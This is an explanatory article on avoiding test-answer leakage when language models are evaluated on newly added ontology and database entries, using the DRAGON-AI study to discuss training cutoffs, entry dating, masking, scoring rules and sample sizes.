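# Preventing test-set leakage when language models are evaluated on new knowledge-base entries

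## Curated knowledge bases, training cutoffs and how test answers leak

A knowledge base is a structured collection of facts that curators maintain. The Gene Ontology describes what genes do, UniProt catalogues proteins, and Wikidata holds general facts. Researchers often test language models on these collections because curators have already checked the answers. They hide part of a record, ask the model to supply it, and compare the model's answer with the hidden part. But anyone can download all three collections, and developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, so a model's training data may already include the answer.

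One defence against leakage is a new-entry test set, which contains only records added to the knowledge base after the model's training cutoff. Testers usually also hide any parts of a record that could reveal the answer.

### One entry, field by field

Many knowledge bases in biology are ontologies, collections of concepts linked by logical relationships such as "is a" and "part of". An entry is a single record in a knowledge base, and ontology editors usually call it a term. The Cell Ontology covers cell types. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,228 terms in the ontology's December 2025 release.

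One of them is "mitral cell", a nerve cell in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals about smell. The entry appears in full in the work of Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*, who tested language models on new terms from ten ontologies. As it stood in 2023, with the definition in paraphrase, it read:

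| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CL:1001502 |
| Name | mitral cell |
| Definition | A large nerve cell that receives signals from smell receptor neurons in the olfactory bulb and sends its own output fibre to the olfactory cortex |
| "Is a" parent | interneuron (CL:0000099) |
| Other relationship | has soma location: olfactory bulb mitral cell layer (UBERON:0004186) |
| Source of the definition | MP:0009954 |

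The identifier is a code for the entry. Its prefix stands for the Cell Ontology, and its digits don't indicate that the cell is a neuron or is involved in smell. The parent places the entry in a hierarchy, so software searching for interneurons also finds mitral cells. The other relationship gives the location of the soma, or cell body, by pointing to an entry in Uberon, a separate anatomy ontology.

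The last row matters because it shows that the Cell Ontology's editors credited their definition to an entry in a different knowledge base. The code MP:0009954 belongs to the Mammalian Phenotype Ontology, which describes the traits of mice and other mammals. RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, gives the code's name on its page *abnormal mitral cell morphology*.

Any of these fields can be the target field, the one the model has to produce. A tester might show the name and relationships and ask for a definition, or show the name and definition and ask for the parent.

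### Who writes entries, and what a release is

A team of editors funded by several research projects maintains the Cell Ontology. They invite requests from anyone on the ontology's public GitHub page. The form for a new term asks for a name, synonyms, a definition with a reference, and the body part to which the cell belongs. Toro and colleagues give the example of a request for "liver-resident natural killer cell" that already included a candidate definition, synonyms and relationships. An editor turns such a request into a proposed change, which other people review, also in public. Much of an entry's text can therefore be online before the entry officially exists.

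Software now writes some of the content in curated knowledge bases. Tan and colleagues describe editors who have a language model draft a definition and then check its assertions against the literature. GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, submitted all eight new terms in the Cell Ontology's release of 26 March 2026. The International Society for Biocuration lists expert curation, automatic rules and a language model that names protein functions among UniProt's methods. A tester who draws answers from UniProt should find out which method produced each one, since agreement with another model's guess is weak evidence that an answer is right.

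A release is a dated, official version of a knowledge base. The Cell Ontology release notes, *obophenotype/cell-ontology* (Tan, Mungall and colleagues, 2026), list 25 new relationships and 18 new synonyms in the March release, in addition to the eight terms. That release came nine days after the previous one. The Cell Ontology's editors now publish about once a month, up from once or twice a year. The Gene Ontology's team keeps a public archive of dated releases, and its announcement *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) links to a file of the changes. A tester can compare two dated releases to find the entries that appear only in the later one.

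Releases also alter old entries. The release notes for 4 November 2025, which Tan, Mungall and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, list six new terms and changes to the definitions of nine existing ones. One of these definitions, for a connective-tissue cell of the ureter, grew from a single short sentence to three long ones. The fields of an entry can therefore have different dates, and an identifier from years ago may have a definition from last month.

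### How entries get into training data

Test answers can enter training data directly, through a knowledge base's own files. OBO Foundry's *Cell Ontology* page offers the whole ontology for download in several formats, and the source files are on GitHub, where developers collect training data. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* describes *The Stack v3*, a dataset drawn from 173 million public GitHub repositories. The dataset may not contain the Cell Ontology, because developers filter such datasets heavily. For example, *Common Corpus* (2025) describes another collection, which excludes csv and json data files from its code.

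The same team converted all of Wikidata to plain text for training. Wikidata stores facts as strings of codes, and the string Q41309, P:27, Q171150 became "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) reports a similar conversion into Dutch sentences, which its builders used instead of Wikipedia because Wikipedia's licence did not suit them. Training on either collection exposes a model to Wikidata's facts as readable text.

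Test answers can also leak indirectly, through copies and quotations. ZFIN's *mitral cell* page, on the website of a zebrafish database, repeats the Cell Ontology's definition word for word. On PubAnnotation, a site for marked-up research articles, the words "mitral cells" in a paper are tagged CL:1001502, so the code appears next to the name outside the ontology's own files. Language models are commonly trained on web pages and papers like these. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) reports that the open dataset behind the OLMo 2 models includes 2,479 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a general copy of the web, and 70 billion from Semantic Scholar, a collection of research papers.

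Language models do not necessarily memorize the entries in their training data. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) found that models could recall only a small fraction of ontology identifiers. The claim by Toro and colleagues that most language models have "effectively memorized most public bio-ontologies" therefore looks too strong, at least for identifiers. Even so, without access to a model's training data, testers cannot tell in advance which entries it has retained.

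### Training cutoffs, and what a score on old entries hides

A training cutoff is a date reported by a model's developer, and the training data includes little or no material from after that date. The version of GPT-4 that Toro and colleagues tested had a cutoff of September 2021, and an open model in the same study had one of February 2023. Outsiders mostly have to trust these dates. *Facts Fade Fast* notes that OpenAI, for example, publishes no detailed breakdown of its training data.

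If an entry is older than the training cutoff, a model can get it right through recall, by reproducing an answer it saw in training, or through inference, by working the answer out from the fields it can see and its general knowledge. A curator who wants help with entries that nobody has written yet cares about inference, because there is nothing to recall for those entries.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 old entries. It recalls the answers to 40 and correctly infers half of the other 60, so it scores 70%. On 100 entries it has never seen, it has no answers to recall, so inferring at the same rate gives it a score of 50%.

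In general, if *r* is the share of entries that a model recalls and *p* is its success rate at inferring the rest, its score on old entries is

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *p*

A single score cannot show how much a model recalls and how much it infers. A result of 70% fits the model above, but it also fits a model that recalls nothing and infers 70% of the answers, and one that recalls 70% and can infer nothing. Of these last two, the first would be very useful to a curator, while the second would be useless.

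Leakage can also put models in the wrong order. A second model that recalls only 10% of the old entries but correctly infers 60% of the rest scores 64% on the old entries, below the first model's 70%. On unseen entries, the second model scores 60% and the first scores 50%.

The drop from 70% to 50% understates how much the model recalled. It recalled 40% of the entries, but it would have got half of those right anyway by inference, so recall raised the score by only 20 points. Dividing the drop by the failure rate on unseen entries gives the true share recalled, 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

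This arithmetic assumes that new entries are as hard as old ones, and they may not be. An ontology that has grown for twenty years probably covered the common cell types early, which would leave rarer and more specialised ones for later. If the new entries are harder and the model infers only 40% of them, the same calculation gives 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 and overstates recall. A low score on new entries can therefore reflect lost recall, harder questions, or both.

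### Four routes of leakage

Leakage is any route by which a model gets test answers it was meant to work out. Toro and colleagues use the word only for answers in the training data, which many researchers call contamination. The wider sense is more practical because a model can also pick up an answer during the test, and choosing entries by date cannot prevent that. Each of the four routes below needs its own safeguard.

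A test answer can leak because the knowledge-base entry itself was in the training data, either in a release file or in a copy on another site. Testing only on entries added after the training cutoff guards against this, but this is only as reliable as the developer's stated cutoff date.

**The content was in the training data in another form.** All eight new definitions in the March 2026 release of the Cell Ontology cite research papers from 2012 to 2025, so a model could have learned the facts without seeing the entries. The tester needs each entry's earliest public date, when its content could first be read anywhere, and should keep only entries for which that date also falls after the training cutoff.

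**Other fields in an entry can reveal the answer.** A model asked to name the mitral cell can copy the name from the relationship "olfactory bulb mitral cell layer" if the tester leaves that relationship visible. Testers can prevent this by masking, which means removing or replacing fields of an entry before the model sees it. Toro and colleagues masked the identifier as well as the target field, because a model that saw the identifier in training might connect it with the rest of the entry.

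**The model looks the answer up during the test.** Many systems use retrieval, which means they search a document store or the web and add what they find to the model's input. DRAGON-AI, for example, retrieves the ten most similar entries by default and uses them as examples. The tester has to keep the test entries out of the store, which is why Toro and colleagues split each ontology into a core and a test set. The tester also has to block web search or restrict it to pages from before the answers became public.

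## Building a test set from entries added after the training cutoff

To build a new-entry test set, a tester needs to know when each model's training data ended and when each entry first became public. The procedure is:

1. List every model in the test, with the training cutoff that its developer reports.
2. Download the latest release of the knowledge base and find the earliest public date of each entry.
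3. Take the latest cutoff on the list, add a safety margin of some months, and discard every entry that is not newer than the resulting date.
4. Draw a random sample from the entries that remain.
5. Delete the sampled entries from any material the model can consult while it answers, such as a store of example entries.
6. Mask the target field and any other field that would give it away.
7. Ask each model for the target field and score its answers against what the curators wrote.

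### The selection rule

Steps 1 to 3 amount to a single formula:

*T* = { *e* in *K* : *d*(*e*) > max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) + *δ* }

Here *K* is the latest release, *d*(*e*) is the earliest public date of entry *e*, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the cutoffs of the *n* models, and *δ* is the safety margin. *T* is the pool from which the tester draws the sample.

A model can recall an entry only if its training data contained the entry's text, which is impossible if the data ends before anyone could read that text. The model therefore recalls none of the entries in *T*, and its score equals its success rate at inference. This holds only if *d*(*e*) is correct and the training data ends before the stated cutoff plus the margin.

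The formula uses the latest cutoff so that every model answers the same questions, but one recent model then moves the threshold later for all of them. *ORQA* (2026), a set of questions about professional knowledge, reports that its post-cutoff samples are small for the newest models, and proposes a separate set drawn only from sources later than the newest model's cutoff. A tester can instead apply a separate threshold to each model. This leaves more questions for the older models, but the scores are harder to compare because the models answer different questions.

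The margin is needed partly because a stated cutoff usually describes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. Developers then train the model on smaller datasets, which can be newer. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) raises this problem with its own result. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a stated cutoff of January 2025, and the physics olympiad exam it was tested on took place that July. But Google released the model in February 2026, so later training could have included the exam. Ruling that out would take a margin of about thirteen months, from the stated cutoff to the release date.

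A long margin after the training cutoff discards many entries, so it helps to check whether a longer one would change the result. *ResearchBench* (2025), which tests models on steps of scientific discovery, lists each model's cutoff where the developer gives one. It also repeats all three of its tasks using only papers published after July 2024, nine months past GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023. Scores stayed stable. A clear drop would have suggested that the original papers were too close to the cutoffs.

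### Finding the date of an entry

A tester can read a Wikipedia article's creation date from its revision history. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a collection of 10,000 articles meant to be newer than the training data of the OLMo 2 models. The researchers fetched the oldest revision of each page and dropped any page created before 1 January 2024. They warn that this check can miss older text, because someone may delete an article and later repost it as a page with a new creation date. An ontology entry that editors remove and re-create under another identifier would pass a creation-date check for the same reason.

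Sometimes the entry is old and only one field is new. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (November 2026) tests model-written definitions on successive releases of Uberon and the Disease Ontology. Its test data includes terms that editors had newly added and older terms that they had newly defined. If the model has to write the definition of a newly defined term, *d*(*e*) should be the date of that definition. The tester should expect the term's name to be in the model's training data already.

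Another approach uses the start dates that many Wikidata facts carry. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) automates it. A Wikidata fact consists of a subject (e.g. Lionel Messi), a relation ("member of sports team") and an object (Paris Saint-Germain). The program groups facts that share a subject and a relation, sorts them by start date, and looks for a change of object after the model's cutoff, such as Messi's move to Inter Miami. It also checks that the new object differs from the old one, since a player may return to a former club. It then finds a Wikipedia article that was revised after the change and mentions both Messi and Inter Miami, and writes a question about his team.

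This procedure selects facts by the date they became true, so it excludes a fact from 2015 that someone added to Wikidata last week. It can be rerun on each new copy of Wikidata without human labour, which is useful because testers need a new test set whenever they want to include a model with a later cutoff. Most ontology terms have no equivalent start date, since a cell type does not begin to exist when a curator describes it.

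### How DRAGON-AI applied the procedure

Toro and colleagues tested DRAGON-AI, published in October 2024, on terms held out from the most recent releases of ten ontologies. They held out the newest terms in each ontology, usually 50, and where they could, they chose terms added after November 2022. The ten test sets contain 490 terms in all.

| Ontology | Release | Oldest test term | Terms | Tasks |
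|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell Ontology | 20 July 2023 | 10 January 2023 | 50 | all three |
| Environment Ontology | 13 February 2023 | 14 May 2021 | 50 | all three |
| FoodOn (food) | 3 May 2023 | 1 January 2023 | 50 | all three |
| Gene Ontology | 27 July 2023 | 3 January 2023 | 50 | all three |
| Human Phenotype Ontology | 21 July 2023 | 16 January 2023 | 50 | relationships, definitions |
| Mondo (diseases) | 2 August 2023 | 1 April 2023 | 50 | all three |
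| Mammalian Phenotype Ontology | 9 August 2023 | 8 February 2023 | 50 | relationships, definitions |
| Ontology of Biological Attributes | 24 August 2023 | 26 November 2022 | 50 | all three |
| Ontology for Biomedical Investigations | 25 July 2023 | 14 December 2022 | 50 | relationships |
| Uberon (anatomy) | 25 July 2023 | 18 January 2023 | 40 | all three |

The models had three tasks. They predicted a term's relationships from its name and text definition. They wrote its text definition from its name and relationships, plus its logical definition if it had one. They also wrote its logical definition, a statement that software can process. For instance, "epithelium of lobular bronchiole" could be defined as an epithelium that is part of a lobular bronchiole. This last task excluded three of the ontologies because their logical definitions were too complex for the system.

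The rest of each ontology, the core, supplied the examples that the system retrieved. Editors often add a new parent together with its children. If the parent and a child both land in the test set, which the date rule does not prevent, the correct answer for the child is missing from the core. A tester should either leave such pairs out or tell the model which new parents are available.

DRAGON-AI also discards any relationship that points to a term missing from the ontology. For "thoracolumbar junction", whose parent in Uberon is "organ part", the system proposed the parent "body junction". Uberon has no such term, so the system dropped the proposal before scoring. With this filter, a model isn't marked wrong for inventing a parent, but it still gets no credit for the real one.

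### Credit for answers that are too general

Toro and colleagues scored relationships by precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's proposed relationships that are correct. Recall here means the share of the ontology's relationships that the model found, not its memory of training data. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Some answers are true but less specific than the ontology. Toro and colleagues give the example of "subiliac lymph node", which Uberon places under "parietal pelvic lymph node". The model answered "lymph node".

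The published paper gives partial credit for such answers, using a quantity called information content:

IC(*t*) = −log P(*t*)

P(*t*) is the probability that a term picked at random from the ontology falls under *t*. Every term falls under the topmost term of a hierarchy, so the topmost term has an information content of zero. A narrow term covers few others, so its information content is high. The credit is ICp / ICe, where ICp is the information content of the predicted term and ICe is that of the expected term. The rest of the point counts as a missed answer.

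Suppose that one in 100 terms falls under "lymph node" and one in 1,000 under "parietal pelvic lymph node". With logarithms to base 10, their information contents are 2 and 3. A model that answers "lymph node" when the correct parent is "parietal pelvic lymph node" scores 2/3 of a point, and the other 1/3 counts as missed. A parent that covers a tenth of the ontology would score 1/3.

This rule inflates precision because an answer that is too general never counts as wrong. For example, a model might propose one parent for each of ten terms, with five exact, four too general, and one wrong. The exact answers get 1 point each and the general ones get 2/3, for a total of 7.67. Precision is then 7.67 / (7.67 + 1), or 0.88, although only half of the answers match the ontology.

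The choice of scoring rule also affected how GPT-3.5 compared with a logical reasoner, a program that deduces parents from an ontology's logical statements. In the preprint, Toro and colleagues counted each over-general answer as half a miss and gave it no positive credit. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.494 on "is a" links, just below the reasoner's 0.504. In the published version, GPT-3.5 scored 0.561 and the reasoner's score was unchanged, though the models had probably not improved between versions. Testers who report a score of this kind should also report the share of exact matches.

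### What the models scored

These are the published results for "is a" links and for definitions, which human evaluators graded from 1 to 5:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Definition accuracy | Definition overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.642 | 3.97 | 3.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.846 | 0.419 | 0.561 | 4.06 | 3.63 |
| Nous Hermes 13B | 0.730 | 0.353 | 0.476 | 3.78 | 3.39 |
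| Logical reasoner | 1.000 | 0.337 | 0.504 | – | – |
| Human curators | – | – | – | 4.33 | 4.07 |

GPT-4 was seldom wrong about a parent, but it found only half of what the ontology contained. Across all types of relationship, its precision fell to 0.802, with recall of 0.505. The reasoner's precision is perfect by construction, because editors run reasoners before each release and the released ontology already agrees with them. The reasoner is still a useful baseline because it has no training data and cannot have memorized anything.

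The ontology is an imperfect answer key. For "right supraclavicular lymph node", Toro and colleagues found that the system had named the correct parent and added a correct relationship placing the node on the right side of the body. The term scored only 0.5 because Uberon's editors had left that relationship out. This problem may be worse in test sets built from new entries, because curators have had less time to correct those entries.

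Toro and colleagues first scored the definitions with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning. GPT-4's definitions scored 0.920 against the curators' versions, but a randomly chosen definition scored 0.838, which leaves little room to separate good definitions from bad. So they had at least two ontology editors or curators grade the definitions from each of nine ontologies, without telling them who or what had written each one. The difference in grades was statistically significant between each model and the curators, but not between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

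Graders who were most confident in their knowledge of a subject saw the largest gap between human and model definitions, while the least confident saw none, so the average gap depends on who does the grading. Hiding the source of the definitions may also not have fully blinded the graders, because those who edit these ontologies could have recognised recent definitions, including their own.

All these scores come from 2023 models. *AI semantics for biomedical data integration* has since reported that AI agents outperform human curators on routine ontology work, including writing consistent definitions. DRAGON-AI is now more useful as an example of test design than as a guide to what current models can do.

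### Checking the dates for each model

Toro and colleagues tested three models but chose their dates based on the training cutoff of the two GPT models, which was September 2021. Terms from late November 2022 came almost fourteen months after that cutoff. Nine of the ten sets meet that standard. The exception is the Environment Ontology, which had too few recent releases.

The paper lists a training cutoff of February 2023 for the open model, Nous Hermes 13B, seventeen months after that of the GPT models. Only the Mondo set, which starts on 1 April 2023, clearly falls after that cutoff. The Mammalian Phenotype set starts on 8 February, within the cutoff month. The other eight sets each contain at least one term from before February, but the published table gives only the oldest date for each set, so readers can't tell how many.

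The open model came last on both tasks in the table, so any help it got from leakage did not change its rank. The true gap between it and the GPT models may be somewhat larger than the gap in scores.

Most of the training data for Nous Hermes 13B may end before February 2023. The model is a further-trained version of Meta's LLaMA, and February 2023 is the date of the LLaMA paper. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that LLaMA's web pages came from 2017 to 2020 and its Wikipedia text from June to August 2022. However, they give no end date for the public GitHub code that made up 4.5% of the training mix, and many ontology projects keep their source files on GitHub.

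A later stage of training used instructions that came almost entirely from GPT-4, according to Nous Research's *Nous Hermes Llama2 13b* page, which describes a successor trained on the same instructions. Text that GPT-4 generated from its training alone could not contain terms from 2023, but its prompts might have contained them. The eight doubtful sets may therefore have less leakage than the February date implies, though the published dates are not enough to confirm this.

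*Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* reports this kind of overlap for each model, as the share of test articles published on or before the model's cutoff. The share ranged from 5% for early models to 40.2% for some recent ones. The researchers further examined the eight models with shares of 24% or more. *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, another version of the study, explains that they asked each model to complete the abstracts of articles from before and after its cutoff. The completions matched the real abstracts equally poorly in both groups, at about 13.5% on a measure of shared word sequences. This makes word-for-word memorization unlikely, although a model can learn an article's findings without learning its wording.

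### How much leakage did the dates prevent?

The main text of DRAGON-AI reports no run on older terms. Without one, readers can't tell how much leakage the date rule avoided. GPT-4 might have scored twenty points higher on terms from before 2021, or about the same. It would have been fairly simple to take 50 older terms from each ontology, remove them from the core, and run them through the same system.

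Wu and colleagues compared models' performance on facts from before and after their training cutoffs. Most of the models did worse on the newer facts. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage had inflated scores on the older facts.

That conclusion is plausible, but the size of the fall doesn't carry over to ontology terms. The models in this test were given a Wikipedia article containing the answer. The article agreed with what a model had learned in training about old facts but conflicted with it on new ones, as when the model had learned Messi's old club. The rise in outdated answers suggests that this conflict caused some of the fall. A newly added cell type usually has no earlier answer to conflict with. Some models' performance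 also began to decline before their cutoffs, which Wu and colleagues attribute to limited coverage of recent events in the training data.

A small gap between scores on old and new questions is also easy to misread. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) compares scores on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* broadcast before and after a model's training cutoff. The open model Qwen2.5-14B answered 65.0% of 8,950 later clues correctly, only slightly below its score on the earlier ones. The paper takes this as evidence that the model relies on general knowledge rather than memorized clues. But a newly written clue broadcast in 2025 can be about a king who died in 1547, so the model may still be recalling the answer from training.

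The same paper sets the boundary at 2025 for Qwen2.5 and reports 95.0% on 300 later clues for Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model. If the researchers used that boundary for both models, some of the clues may predate Claude's training cutoff.

Old and new entries may differ in difficulty, so a tester can instead keep the questions fixed and change the model. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* does this with data on antibodies published in 2022. It compares the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Toro and colleagues also used, with two later versions whose cutoff was December 2023. Only the later versions could have been trained on the data. With 16 examples in the prompt, only one of the later versions differed significantly from the older one. With 32 examples, the later versions did no better, and in some cases did significantly worse.

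The researchers conclude that leakage probably did not affect their results. Their comparison is indirect, because the later version of GPT-4 differs from the earlier one in more than its training dates. If the later version is generally worse at some skill, that decline could cancel out an advantage from leakage. Comparing versions still suits ontologies, because it doesn't require older terms of matching difficulty. It works best alongside a run on older terms, since the two controls have different weaknesses.

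### New entries are an unusual sample

Under the date rule, testers can use only entries added after the cutoff, so the test set's topics depend on what curators chose to add in that period. Toro and colleagues acknowledge that the terms added in one year may not represent the whole ontology. Editors often work through one area at a time or add a batch of terms for a particular project. If 30 of 50 new terms concern the same organ, the score mostly measures how well a model handles that organ.

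The logical definition task shows how much a date rule can remove. Seven ontologies were eligible, but the paper reports results for only four because the others had too few logical definitions among their new terms or had definitions in an unsuitable form. Scores varied widely. In the preprint, Toro and colleagues suggest that the Ontology of Biological Attributes did best because its logical definitions are the simplest and most regular.

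Small samples add random error. If each of *n* terms is one independent question and a model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*). That is about 14 percentage points for 50 terms and about 4 for all 490. The uncertainty is larger when terms come in batches, because a model that gets one right will probably get similar terms in the batch right too.

Comparisons between models on a single ontology are therefore unreliable. In the preprint's figures for "is a" links, GPT-4 had higher precision than GPT-3.5 on FoodOn (0.935 against 0.821) but lower precision on the Gene Ontology (0.867 against 0.950). The models may have different strengths, but with about 50 terms in each set, chance could account for much of the reversal.

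Testers can measure some of the mismatch between new terms and the rest of an ontology by comparing the two groups' subject areas, depth in the hierarchy and number of relationships. They can then give more weight to the kinds of term that are underrepresented in the new set. Weighting cannot help with a subject in which editors added no terms that year.

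## When releases are irregular and new entries are few

To test DRAGON-AI, Toro and colleagues wanted 50 terms from each of ten ontologies, all added after November 2022. They could not meet this target for two of them. The Environment Ontology (ENVO), which covers subjects such as habitats, weather and pollutants, was last released in February 2023, so they filled its set with terms from 2021 and 2022. The oldest dates from 14 May 2021, about four months before the September 2021 cutoff of the two GPT models. Uberon, the anatomy ontology, had few new terms in 2023, and its set has only 40.

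Toro and colleagues explain in the methods section that they used older terms for ENVO, but in the discussion they write that they used only terms added after the cutoff of the major GPT models. The second statement is wrong for at least one ENVO term and possibly for many.

Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of ENVO* lists a release on the date of the oldest test term, with about 160 new terms that range from "ghost fishing" to "winter blizzard". If Toro and colleagues dated ENVO terms by release, all of these terms share that date, and any number of them could be in the test set. If they used the date on which an editor created each term, the match may be a coincidence.

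Uberon's shortfall looks avoidable. Its oldest test term dates from 18 January 2023, more than fifteen months after the GPT cutoff. Terms from late 2021 and 2022 would also have been new to the GPT models, and adding ten of them would have completed the set. Toro and colleagues included terms from before the cutoff for ENVO but used none from the first fifteen months after it for Uberon, and they don't explain why.

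### How many usable entries to expect

A tester can estimate the supply of usable entries before building anything:

*N* ≈ *λ* × (*R* − *c* − *δ*)

Here *λ* is the number of entries that curators add per month, *R* is the date of the latest release, *c* is the training cutoff and *δ* is the safety margin, with the time in brackets measured in months. A negative result means there are no usable entries. Because the time is counted to the latest release, not to the day of the test, a knowledge base with active editors and rare releases can still have no usable entries.

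*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (2025) reports 768 new terms between the releases of November 2022 and July 2025, so *λ* for the Gene Ontology is about 24 new terms a month. ENVO has no published rate, but its 50 test terms reached back 21 months, which suggests two or three a month in that period. The timeline below assumes constant rates of 2 a month for ENVO and 24 for the Gene Ontology, no safety margin, and a Gene Ontology release close to each date. The rates are illustrative, since real additions come in bursts.

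| Date | Usable ENVO terms | Usable Gene Ontology terms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2021 (GPT cutoff) | 0 | 0 |
| 12 February 2023 (day before an ENVO release) | 0 | 390 |
| 13 February 2023 (ENVO release) | 33 | 390 |
| 27 July 2023 (Gene Ontology release used in DRAGON-AI) | 33 | 530 |
| 5 February 2024 (next ENVO release) | 56 | 680 |

The supply of new terms from ENVO stays flat for months and then jumps. A safety margin sharpens the contrast with the Gene Ontology. If the tester accepts only terms from December 2022 onwards, as Toro and colleagues intended, ENVO's February 2023 release provides about 5 terms from a window of two and a half months. The Gene Ontology's July release provides about 190 from a window of eight months.

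Irregular releases are worse for testers than regular ones with the same average gap. If releases are evenly spaced, a tester who starts on a random day finds that the latest one is, on average, half a gap old. With uneven spacing, the random day is more likely to fall in one of the long gaps, and the average age becomes

Σ*g*² / (2 × Σ*g*)

where each *g* is the length of one gap. The seven ENVO releases from June 2020 to February 2025 have gaps of 338, 640, 357, 11, 136 and 219 days. The latest release was therefore 211 days old on average, compared with 142 days if the same seven releases had been evenly spaced. The two releases that came eleven days apart in February 2024 hardly helped.

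### What a small test set costs

A small set gives an imprecise score. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this, and it behaves better than the simple margin of error when samples are small or scores are close to 0% or 100%. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, the interval is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a model that gets 80% right, it gives:

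| Number of entries | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 40 | 65% to 90% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 74% to 85% |
| 500 | 76% to 83% |

Uberon's ten missing terms widened the interval by only about two and a half points. But with only ten entries in total, the same score could come from a model that is right half the time or one that is nearly always right.

The figures also help with the choice Toro and colleagues faced for ENVO, between the full set of terms and a smaller set without the older ones. Suppose 17 of the 50 terms predate the cutoff, and a model correctly infers half of the answers it doesn't recall. If it recalls 40% of the older terms, it scores 70% on those and 50% on the rest. Its score on the full set is then 57%, about 7 points higher than it would be without recall.

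The full set has less random error than the 33 newer terms alone (about 7 points against 9), but it adds a bias of about 7 points because the model recalls some of the older terms. The random error and bias combine to √(7² + 7²), or about 10 points, so the smaller set is slightly more accurate. If the model recalls only 10% of the older terms, the bias falls below 2 points and the full set is more accurate.

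The tester doesn't know what share of the entries the model recalls, so they can't calculate in advance which test set would give the more accurate result. I would favour the smaller set, because readers can judge random error from the published interval but can't detect bias from it.

ENVO supplied only 50 of the 490 terms in the DRAGON-AI evaluation, so a 7-point bias in its score would shift the average over all terms by less than one point. Toro and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on just the Cell Ontology, Uberon and ENVO, in which the models could read requests from GitHub. If they used the full test sets, ENVO supplied 50 of the 140 terms, and any leakage through it would affect the average more than three times as much.

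### Which date counts

An entry can have several dates. Its creation date is when an editor created it. Its commit date is when someone saved it to the project's repository, the shared store of source files. Its release date is when it first appeared in an official version, and its last-modified date is when someone last changed any part of it.

The tester needs the earliest public date, and which of the four dates comes closest to it depends on how the knowledge base publishes entries. Many ontologies have public repositories, so anyone can read a term as soon as an editor commits it. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), an archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other molecules, keeps new structures private until it releases them. The two invented entries below show what happens with a cutoff of 30 September 2021.

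| Date used | Ontology term | Result | Protein structure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created or deposited | 2 August 2021 | rightly excluded | 2 August 2021 | wrongly excluded |
| Committed to a public repository | 9 August 2021 | rightly excluded | – | – |
| Released | 13 February 2023 | wrongly included | 12 January 2022 | rightly included |
| Last modified | 5 February 2024 | wrongly included | 14 January 2026 | included by luck |

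Using the release date for the ontology term admits an entry to the test set that the model may have seen. Using the deposit date for the structure only excludes a usable entry, but it could exclude many. RCSB PDB (2026) reports that of the 5,306 structures deposited in the first quarter of 2026, 84.6% were on hold until publication of the related paper and another 10.8% until a set date.

Last-modified dates are the least useful, because curators constantly revise old entries. Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators have reviewed, had 576,073 entries in November 2026. Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026) lists 332 entries added since the previous release and 506,048 with revised annotations. A tester who selected entries by last-modified date would get about 1,500 old ones for each new one. The PDB could have a similar problem. wwPDB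 (2025), the partnership that runs the archive, announced updates to existing entries that contain metals, and proteins with metals make up about 30% of the archive.

In UniProt, a protein usually enters the unreviewed section first. Its sequence becomes public at least eight weeks after import, typically with only basic information and no curated text (UniProt, 2018). When curators review the protein later, it counts as new to Swiss-Prot, the reviewed section, although its sequence has been public for months or years. The Swiss-Prot date may therefore suit a test on the curated description of the protein's function, but not one on its sequence.

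The dates inside a file can also be missing or faulty. Compared with the previous release, ENVO's July 2024 release adds a "created" property, so testers can't assume that earlier files have it. The 20 October 2025 release repaired date values that were not in a valid format (Buttigieg, Mungall and colleagues, 2025, *EnvironmentOntology/envo*). A script that sorts terms by such values could skip some terms or put them in the wrong order. Comparing archived releases or reading the repository's history is more reliable than using these dates.

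### Current release schedules

| Knowledge base | Recent releases | Time between releases | New entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENVO | 19 August and 20 October 2025 | 11 days to 21 months since 2020 | no steady rate |
| Gene Ontology | 23 January, 25 March, 19 May and 19 June 2026 | 1 to 2 months | about 24 a month |
| Swiss-Prot | four from 28 January to 4 November 2026 | about 13 weeks | 332 in the November release |
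| PDB | every Wednesday | 1 week | about 330 a week |

The PDB is the easiest of the four to plan around. According to PDBj's *The release schedule of PDB data*, all partner sites update every Wednesday at 00:00 UTC. The archive released 4,286 structures in the first quarter of 2026, so even a one-month window would contain more than a thousand.

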